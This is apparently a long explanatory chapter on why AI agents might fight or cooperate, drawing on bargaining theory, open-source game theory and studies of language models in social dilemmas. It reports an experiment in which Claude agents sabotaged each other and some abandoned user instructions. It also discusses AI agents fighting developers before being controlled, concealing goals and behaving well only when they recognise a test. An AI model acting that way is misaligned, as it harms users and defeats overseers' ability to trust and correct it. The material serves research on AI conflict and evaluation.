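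Surprise leaves no division that both sides prefer to attacking when the difference it makes to A's chance of winning is larger than the combined costs of fighting. In the first example, A won with probability 0.6. Suppose instead that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. After subtracting each side's cost of 0.1, A can expect 0.65 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so at least one side always gains by attacking. Surprise changes A's chance by 0.3 here, while the combined costs are 0.2. Fearon doubts that surprise alone has caused many wars, and thinks that it more often narrows the bargaining range and makes the other problems harder to solve. Surprise alone may cause conflict more often between software agents if one can disable another before it responds.

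A shift in power can cause a war even when surprise gives no advantage. Suppose A and B share an income of 1 a year for two years. B would win a fight with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year. The winner takes all the remaining income, and a fight costs each side 0.1. If B fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, A can demand 0.9 next year, because B will then expect only 0.1 from fighting. Even if A gives B all of this year's income, B gets only 1.1 in total. So B attacks now, and A can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

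Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.8 in each year, which would be worth 1.6 to B and 0.4 to A. But A would gain by breaking the deal next year, and B knows this. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Neither side is hiding anything or being unusually greedy.

The rising side can sometimes avoid the war by giving up part of its future strength. If A could visibly limit its chance of winning next year to just under 0.4, B would do slightly better by waiting, provided that A let it have all of this year's income. A would then get about 0.5 over the two years instead of 0.3.

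*Conflict*, a section of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, lists power shifts among the factors that could lead AI agents to fight each other or people. People who expect an AI system to outgrow their control may prefer fighting now to accepting whatever terms it will impose later, even if both sides would prefer a fair arrangement that lasted. An AI agent that expects its developers to become better at controlling it may prefer to fight now for the same reason.

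The problem is harder when the thing in dispute is a source of strength, as strategic territory is for states. An agent that gives a rival half of its computing power to settle one dispute may be weaker in the next, and the rival can't easily promise not to use the advantage.

### Promises that clash

When agents fight because they can't make binding promises, giving them that ability may not solve the problem, since an agent that can bind itself to a fair settlement can also bind itself to a greedy one.

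Return to the first example, where A wins with probability 0.6 and any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. Before they meet, each agent decides whether to yield to the other's terms or to insist on terms of its own and fight if it doesn't get them. If both are willing to yield, they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. An agent that insists gets 0.05 more from one that yields. If both insist, their demands add up to 1.1, and they fight. The table gives A's payoff first:

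| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| **A insists** | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.30 |

If A insists, it gains 0.05 when B yields and loses 0.05 when B insists, so A does better to insist whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to yield. The same is true of B. If each thinks the other will probably yield, both insist and they fight, even though neither hid its strength or broke its word.

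An agent that can commit first and make sure the other sees it has an advantage, because the other then does better to yield. This gives each agent a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully or learned what the other has already committed to. Clifton calls this the commitment races problem. The problem remains even if every commitment is perfectly credible, because agents sometimes still have to commit before they know what others have done.

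Conditional promises may reduce the damage. An agent could bind itself to its demand but add that, if the other's demand is incompatible, both should move to a second round of bargaining under different rules, and to a third if that fails. The two agents then need to agree only on a procedure. They still have to adopt compatible procedures before the dispute, but agreement may be easier to reach at that stage.

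### Preferences that make fighting cheaper

So far A and B have cared only about their own share, but a spiteful agent also values another's loss. Suppose each now counts half of whatever the other receives as a loss to itself. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to A. A will accept no share below about 0.57, because B receives more from a settlement than from fighting. Similarly, B will accept no share below about 0.37. The range of settlements both would accept, which previously gave A between 0.5 and 0.7, shrinks to between 0.57 and 0.63, a third of its former width. If each minded the other's gains as much as it valued its own, both would accept only a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

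Clifton considers purely spiteful agents, which want only to harm the other side, quite unlikely. Clifton also considers completely unforgiving agents unlikely, meaning those that would rather punish the other side forever than accept anything less than their preferred settlement. Milder forms of both matter more because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. A small misjudgment of B's strength can then start a fight that a wider range would have prevented.

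AI training could produce spite without anyone intending it. If two agents each earn 10 points, and one spends 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, it wins 9 to 7. A developer who keeps the winner of each match will keep this saboteur, even though it would have earned more by leaving its opponent alone. In a pool of 1,000 agents ranked by total score, the saboteur would finish behind the 998 agents it didn't harm. So the danger is greatest when developers reward an agent for beating a few particular opponents.

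Biologists have studied how evolution could favour spite for similar reasons, and Clifton extends the argument to AI training by analogy. In one economic model Clifton cites, unforgiving bargainers can persist in a population if more flexible reasoning carries a penalty. These models describe how such preferences might arise but don't estimate how often training produces them.

An AI's preferences might also become more hostile because it misreads people. Negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, even when another deal would be better for both. An AI that learns from their behaviour could mistake this error for a wish to see the other side lose, and adopt that wish itself.

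### Reading each other's code

The most hopeful reply to these arguments is that AI agents may be able to show each other how they make decisions. Other agents can inspect a program's source code in a way that no one can inspect a person's mind. An agent could therefore prove how strong it is, or show that it will keep a promise. Clifton also describes agents that jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

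Game theorists have worked out how visible code could make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Conitzer and Oesterheld present the simplest cooperative case, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

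This works in a single round. Unlike Hofstadter's argument, it should also satisfy causal decision theorists, because a player who changes their program changes what the opponent's program does. But the programs must match exactly. One extra space would fail the test, and two charitable funds with different causes would probably not run identical software.

Programs could instead predict each other by simulation, but if each begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. A design by Oesterheld avoids this by cooperating outright with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise running the opponent's program and copying its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets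 3 in 1 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation.

A third approach uses mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, both find a proof and cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

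1. Imagine that *P* had a proof. It would also prove that the second program cooperates, so the first program would find it and cooperate. The second program would do the same for the same reason. *P* would then be true.
2. Step 1 uses only the text of the two programs, so the proof system can go through it too. The system therefore proves the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
3. Löb's theorem says that a system of this kind can prove such a statement only if it can also prove *P* itself.
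4. *P* therefore has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The third step is surprising. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" for a given statement *P*, it can also prove *P*. So although the conditional seems harmless, a sound system can't prove it for every statement.

The two programs need not have the same code, as long as each follows this rule and can analyze the other's code. Neither can be exploited, because a system that proves only true statements will never prove that a defector cooperates. A real program must stop searching for a proof at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms by computer that two copies of a version with a limit on proof length cooperate if the limit is large enough.

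A small change in the rule can reverse the result. Duclaux and colleagues also examine a more generous-sounding program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of it defect, because the same argument works with "defect" in place of "cooperate". When it meets the cautious program, which defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate, the generous program cooperates and the cautious one defects. Their actions must be opposite because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. Since the cautious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

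Visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by submitting a different one. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs in which those that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, but when the researchers used a larger set of ten programs, 2.5 percent of populations did not. The researchers wrote or selected all these programs, so the simulation is better evidence of the logic than of which programs real developers or agents would submit.

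### Language models that read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use this kind of transparency. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, since superseded, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they replaced nearly every name with random strings.

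This suggests models can follow a program's logic without relying on its labels. But the test used only one very simple partner and ten rounds, so a strategy that defected in round eleven would have counted as cooperative. An accuracy of 88 percent is not enough for reliable trust if the programs a model misjudges are the ones designed to mislead it.

In a second experiment, copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Each pair wrote new programs ten times, and each time both could first read the other's previous code. The programs also received each other's current code while they played. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception, including code designed to mislead a reader.

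All three kinds generally scored best against the honest agents, which lost a little to the others. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often and wrote nearly all the feints, but didn't score much higher than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate which kinds of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game where players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure score-maximisers displaced both.

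The programs relied on reading code mostly in the first attempt. After that, they usually responded to the opponent's earlier moves, like tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Because the games were repeated, much of the cooperation may have come from the threat of retaliation, so the experiment is only weak evidence that transparency caused it.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament among programs written by people, analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament instead let programs simulate each other safely. The paper replaces code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model reads and interprets. Prose would be easier for many agents to use, but it can be interpreted in more than one way, so it lacks the certainty of a proof.

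### How far inspection would help

In the two-year example, visible code could prevent the war. If A showed B a program that takes only 0.2 next year and that A can't alter, B would have no reason to attack. But the agents may not have such programs in time. Clifton suggests that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine one another or design trustworthy successors. Even if they could build more transparent versions of themselves, the work might take so long that an agent attempting it would fall behind its rivals.

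Inspection also has to reveal what the agent will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change how their programs behave without changing what the other observes, the players are back in the original game, without visible programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player could then replace a cooperative program with an identical-looking one that defects. The researchers compare this to testing an AI model from outside, which can deter bad behaviour only if the model can't tell tests from real situations.

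Their simulations suggest that partial information can still help. Cooperation mostly increased when programs had more information about each other's identity, with a few exceptions when they had very little. But these were simple, fixed programs. A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and no one can yet predict its behaviour by reading them, as one can with a short program. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) starts to adapt the theory to such systems. Each player chooses a list of numerical settings, and its behaviour can depend on the other player's settings. The mathematics therefore doesn't require symbolic programs, though this doesn't make the settings of a large model any easier to interpret.

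Even with perfect access to an agent's code, others may be unable to learn some facts about it. Its willingness to fight could depend on so many details that they could learn it only by simulating the agent in many situations, which takes a lot of computation. Proofs have a similar limitation. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving a search has failed can take more steps than the search itself. A cautious program may therefore defect against a harmless partner because the proof that the partner is harmless is too long for the program to check.

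An agent may also be able to disclose its code but refuse because a rival could use the information to attack it. Clifton proposes that each agent send a copy of itself to a place where the copies can inspect each other and report only what the agents need to settle. Alternatively, one side could reveal its military strength on condition that the other has bound itself not to exploit any secrets it learns. Clifton reports, from work with Anthony DiGiovanni, that agents that can disclose conditionally and make binding commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available. The result depends on both abilities, and agents could still settle on a worse equilibrium.

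People might one day inspect an AI agent, but the agent couldn't read a human's mind in return. One-way inspection can be enough when people move first, as with the agent that changed its goals to win trust. But an agent that must act first has to rely on a human promise, which needs other support, such as an enforceable contract.

Finally, a greater ability to make commitments may cause fights that would not otherwise happen. Suppose an agent threatens to destroy 0.3 of another's property unless it receives 0.2. The agent would lose 0.1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so if it can't bind itself to do so, others can ignore it. But suppose it can bind itself in a way that everyone can verify, and must do so before it knows whom it faces. Some targets give in, while others have bound themselves never to do so. If half refuse, the agent gains 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per threat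 on average, so it makes threats. It then carries out half of them, and each time the two sides lose 0.4 between them. The agent would lose on average only if more than two thirds of targets refused.

Clifton therefore warns that making agents slightly better at committing could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove some causes of conflict. Unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where Clifton worked, supports the warning. One proposed safeguard is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it reacts to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against something its overseers value. If negotiations fail and the other side carries out its threat, it only simulates some clouds. This protects the overseers only if those making threats believe the AI will concede as much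 to prevent the clouds as to prevent real harm.

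## Measuring whether present AI agents cooperate

Researchers put language models into games and record what they do, because inspecting a model's internals doesn't yet reveal how it will treat a partner. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told each model that it and another player each had 100 points. The model could keep its points or give them to the other player, who would receive double. The other player had the same choice at the same time. If both give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other with 300. These are Bill and Rose's payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, multiplied by 100.

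OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave its points away in 95 of 100 trials. When other researchers gave it the same payoffs with different instructions, it cooperated only about half the time. It is hard to judge from such figures how cooperative a model is without knowing how the researchers built the test.

### Goals, partners and rounds

Li and Shirado did not tell the model what to aim for, saying only that everything else, such as preferable strategies, was uncertain. A model that gives its points away under these instructions may be counting the other player's points as a benefit. If so, it isn't facing a prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem in CoopEval by instructing every model to maximize its own points. But a model that then defects is doing what it was asked, which gives little idea of how it would behave without that instruction. Assigned roles can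 also change the result. Tewolde and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers made models more cooperative by telling them to adopt a prosocial persona.

In a single-round game, nobody has to play the partner, because the model chooses before it learns anything about the partner. Over several rounds, the partner's behaviour affects the result. A model that copies its partner's last move will keep cooperating with a generous partner and hardly ever cooperate with a hostile one. If the partner is a copy of the model, a high score may show only that two identical programs behave the same way. Researchers can instead use simple hand-written strategies as partners, which makes results easier to compare, but real partners are less predictable.

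Knowing when a game will end can be enough to determine whether players cooperate. Suppose both players know that the game has ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the tenth, so self-interested players defect in it. Their choices in the ninth then have no effect on the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. Researchers therefore usually don't tell the players which round is last, or they end the game at random. They also have to choose how many past rounds a model can see, since it can only reward or punish behaviour it has a record of.

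Finally, researchers must choose how to score the model. The share of cooperative moves is easy to count, but it counts trusting a known cheat the same as repaying a loyal partner. Points show whether the model's behaviour was profitable, but they depend heavily on who else was playing.

### Familiar games and staged situations

Scholars have written about the prisoner's dilemma since the 1950s, and much of that writing is probably in the models' training data. A model that recognizes the game may repeat a textbook answer that it wouldn't apply to a real disagreement over a shared server. Some prompts even name the game, such as the one in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which begins by telling the agents that they are in a public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because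 the game is simple or the training data contain so much about it.

Small details of wording can also affect the results. Li and Shirado labelled giving "Option A" and keeping "Option B", so a model that tended to pick the first option would have looked generous. That tendency can't explain all of GPT-4o's behaviour, because it chose Option A in only 13 of 100 trials of another of their games, where Option A meant giving up points to punish a partner who had given nothing. GPT-4o also gave away exactly half its points in 99 percent of trials of a game with no labelled options.

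A model may also notice that it is being tested. Li and Shirado's instructions told every model that it was participating in a study. If a model behaves better when it thinks researchers are watching, such tests will make it look more cooperative than it is. They could also make a model look less cooperative than it is, since a model that treats points as meaningless might take them from a partner even if it would not cheat a customer.

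### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning models write out a series of intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them with mathematics and planning. Li and Shirado compared four such models with versions that answer more directly. They used the game with 100 points and a public goods game in which four players could each contribute 100 points to a pot that doubled and paid out equally. This table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated:

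| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking** | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1** | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking** | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude is the cleanest comparison, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and it had one of the smallest drops. The other pairs are separate models that may differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so reasoning isn't necessary for defection.

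Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in a set number of steps. In the public goods game, it cooperated in 96 percent of trials when it answered at once and in 33 percent when it took 15 steps. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again also more than halved cooperation. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last of five was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although nobody had told it to be self-interested.

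In a repeated version, groups of four models played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. When two of each played together, GPT-4o at first contributed 95 percent of the time and o1 contributed 20 percent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, until the group's cooperation settled below 50 percent. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but groups with more o1 members earned less overall.

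Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, each starting every round with 20 tokens. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. In the group with sanctions, a member could pay one token to give another member one token or to take three from them. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. As in Li and Shirado's games, the instructions stated no goal.

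Copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the experiment the researchers based theirs on. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were five tokens or fewer. People in the original experiment enforced cooperation mainly by punishing, but every language model rewarded more often than it punished.

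Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested a third reasoning model, o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. At high effort, however, the agents earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. They used punishment more, relative to rewards, than any other model, and each punishment destroys four tokens. The researchers could afford only one run at high effort, so the result may be due to chance, but it shows how a group can contribute fairly well and still earn little.

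DeepSeek-V3 also behaved differently in the two studies. It contributed in only 23 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's game, but in the repeated game it contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens on average and never gave five or fewer. The repeated game had later rounds, possible rewards and partial contributions, any of which could explain the difference. A model's behavior in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

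### Newer models in a single round

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, most from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and the older GPT-4o. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Another was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it also receives $2 from the other. Each player gains by naming a price slightly below the other's, which drives both prices down to $2, much as the vending machine agents undercut each other on bottles of water.

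When the models played a single round with no added rules, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but only a fifth in the public goods game. The average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned trust or the good of the group. The same models cooperated far more when Tewolde and colleagues added rules such as enforceable contracts, so a failure to see the benefits of cooperation does not by itself explain why they defected.

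Two of the models that defected were not reasoning models, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers asked one of the two, Qwen3-30B, to reason step by step before it answered. Only the other, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, answered directly.

How often GPT-4o cooperates can depend heavily on the set-up. Li and Shirado's public goods game and the one in CoopEval both return half of each contribution to the contributor. In Li and Shirado's game, GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time when it had no stated goal and answered at once, but 33 percent of the time with 15 steps of reasoning. In CoopEval, where it reasoned step by step and was also told to maximize its own points, it contributed about 20 percent of the time. Reasoning may account for most of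 the change and the instructions for the rest, but nobody varied the two separately in the same game.

Even the cooperation that remained may not have been generous. Tewolde and colleagues found examples in which GPT-4o identified one action as dominant but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperative partner, both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium. Some of the models' moves, both cooperative and uncooperative, are therefore mistakes.

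### What a longer memory does

In theory, memory helps cooperation, because agents can reward partners who have treated them well. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models that anyone can download. Copies of each model played each other in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents to aim for long-term rewards and informed them that another round was very likely, usually with a probability of 99 percent. They varied how many of the most recent rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

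When they could see no past rounds, most models defected in most rounds. Seeing one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then fell as the visible history grew longer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds but in only 21 percent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher once the agents could see a few past rounds.

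Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that a long record keeps old defections visible. Suppose an agent defects by chance in one round out of 50. A record of two rounds will contain a defection 4 percent of the time, but a record of 80 rounds will contain at least one 80 percent of the time. If seeing a defection makes the other agent defect, that defection also stays on the record, and the two may never return to cooperating.

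An experiment with false records supports this. In a trust game, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which both agents had cooperated. The record was as long as before, but cooperation rose substantially in all five models. In another experiment, agents that could see 80 rounds defected more than their opponents, which could see only two.

Reasoning often made the problem worse. In one game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered immediately but only 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning reduced the model's cooperation most in this game, and it cooperated almost perfectly in the other three even while reasoning.

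The models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future in their reasoning. To test whether such reasoning caused the cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to nearly 100 percent in that game, and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, which wasn't in the training examples. But 98 percent of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead.

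Unlike the defections in CoopEval's single rounds, these fail even by a selfish standard. When a game is 99 percent likely to continue, two agents that keep defecting lose points that both could have had. This suggests that some failures to cooperate come from poor judgement rather than a wish to exploit anyone.

### How long the game will last

A self-interested agent should change its behaviour as the expected number of remaining rounds falls. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments that tested for this. Most had 24 players, made up of two copies each of two language models and ten fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The players met in pairs. Both earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner got nothing. The researchers told the models to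 maximize their total score. After each of five phases, high-scoring players could gain copies and low-scoring ones could be eliminated.

The match ended after each round with a fixed probability, which the models knew. Let *s* be the chance of another round, and suppose the partner cooperates until someone betrays it and then always defects. An agent that always cooperates with this partner expects 3/(1 − *s*) points. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 5 + *s*/(1 − *s*) on average. Cooperating is better when

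3/(1 − *s*) > 5 + *s*/(1 − *s*), or *s* > 1/2.

The table compares these values, ignoring the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds per match, with how often the two more advanced models cooperated against all partners:

| Chance that the match ends after a round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
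| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.33 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini looked much alike in the long matches. In the shortest matches, where cooperation no longer benefited them, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than ever. Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o-mini died out.

The models also wrote a short explanation of every move, nearly 32,000 in all. Two other language models reviewed a random tenth of these and recorded whether each explanation mentioned how long the match might last and whether it included a guess about the opponent's strategy. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini mentioned match length in 146 of the 148 explanations on which both reviewing models agreed. GPT-4o-mini mentioned it in three of ten such explanations and cooperated in all ten cases. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 percent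 chance that the match would end, then chose to cooperate because doing so might build trust.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning helped to determine their moves and that the models weren't just repeating what they had read. The first claim is plausible, since the models reasoned before they chose, but an explanation can accompany a decision without causing it. A stronger test would be to change the reasoning and see whether the move changes too. The second claim is harder to accept, because textbooks also teach players to defect when the game is likely to end soon. The researchers ran each of the main tournaments only once, with small models that are now out of date, and ten explanations are too few to reveal much about GPT-4o-mini.

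### Three agents and one codebase

People will more often ask an agent to work on software that other agents are also changing than to play the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic based its August 2026 experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at the start. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

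The agents could not carry out all three instructions, but they still had something to gain from a settlement. If they kept undoing one another's work, nobody would get a working program in any language. They could avoid this by agreeing on one language or asking a person to choose.

All the models Anthropic tested soon wrongly assumed that they were failing because the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They locked rivals out of the system, shut down rivals' programs and disguised their own code as another agent's work. The sabotage became more aggressive as the others responded. Each agent had been given only a task, with no instruction to attack anyone.

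Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended: one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access; all but one agent gave up; all three agreed on how to end the conflict, which counted as a truce; or the conflict was never settled. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes. In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked a human to step in.

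Anthropic rejects the conclusion that greater capability makes agents more cooperative, even though Mythos 5 is newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, because the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace. Anthropic counted an episode as a truce even when one agent had already won by force and then restored the others' access, so the 98 percent includes episodes in which agents did real damage first. Models that are better at carrying out their plans can also use force sooner, and a more capable model that didn't stop to reconsider would be more dangerous than a less capable one.

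Other experiments by Anthropic had mixed results. When groups of four agents had to pool their separate facts to make a decision, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with between 17 and 36 percent for other models. But when larger groups built a computer game together, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Anthropic suspects that successful settlements depend partly on whether a model considers how others see the situation, and that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do so.

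Anthropic is right that its data don't establish that capability causes cooperation. The models differ in training as well as ability, and only a handful were tested, all of them Claude models playing against copies of themselves. Still, Mythos 5, one of the more capable models, reached a truce in nearly every episode, and anyone who thinks capability is irrelevant has to explain that result.

Agents could also cooperate by agreeing to a truce that leaves their users worse off. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, apparently without anyone asking the users.

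### Reading the results together

The newer models in CoopEval nearly always defected, yet Mythos 5 nearly always made peace in Anthropic's experiment. Different incentives explain much of this apparent conflict. In a single round, an agent told to maximize its own points does better by defecting, whatever the other agent does. In the dispute over the program, continued sabotage could prevent every agent from finishing its task. A capable agent that cared only about its assignment might well defect in the first case and seek a truce in the second.

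It is harder to explain this way why some Mythos agents gave up a victory. An agent that cared only about its instructions should have kept the others locked out and finished the job. The agents that gave up may have come to see their behaviour as wrong, or they may have expected a person to discover the sabotage and reverse it. Anthropic could help separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with a rival that can't return and a takeover that nobody will notice. If agents still made peace, fear of the consequences would be a less likely reason.

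The effect of reasoning also varies by model, so the studies don't support a general rule that it makes models selfish. Reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in some models from 2024 and early 2025, but barely changed it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In repeated games, Gemini 2.5 Flash used reasoning to keep cooperating when that was profitable, and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in most of its games. A more cautious reading is that reasoning can weaken a habit of being nice, leaving the model to follow whatever goal it has or thinks it has. If so, more capable agents may lose the habit of cooperating, and any cooperation that depends on incentives will stop when the incentives do.

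All these conclusions are provisional. The newest models in the game studies date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The studies also differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute the contrast between their results to a single cause.

### Testing for a concealed goal

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers either assigned the agent's goal or left it unstated. An agent hiding a goal of its own might pass them all. For example, if it wanted to keep its developers' trust until it was stronger, it would cooperate for the same reason as the waiting agents in the earlier comparison of grabbing and cooperating.

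To reveal such a goal, a test has to create a situation in which agents with and without it would act differently. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 percent chance that an agent has a concealed goal, and that an honest agent would always pass the test. If an agent with the concealed goal would always pass too, a pass leaves the estimate at 10 percent. If it would fail 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to

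(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2 percent.

But if the agent recognizes the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, it fails only 40 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 6 percent. Repeating the test may not help, because an agent that recognized it once will probably recognize it again.

To test whether an agent would defect, researchers need it to believe that it could do so successfully without being found out. A realistic job is more likely to create that belief than a named game with round-number payoffs. Researchers could also compare how the agent does the same job with obvious monitoring and with apparently none. If it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching, its good behaviour under observation doesn't reliably predict what it will do unobserved. If it behaves the same, it may be honest, or it may have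 suspected that it was being tested both times.

Researchers can also learn more by varying what the agent can gain, since many goals could lead to the same choice. In the tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini looked similar until the researchers shortened the matches. Researchers could similarly offer an agent more computing power, a longer life or a chance to protect its current goals, in exchange for some progress on its assigned task. If the agent repeatedly accepted one of these trades, that would be evidence of what it wants. But the offers would have to include something useful for the agent's hidden goal, and researchers may not guess what that is.

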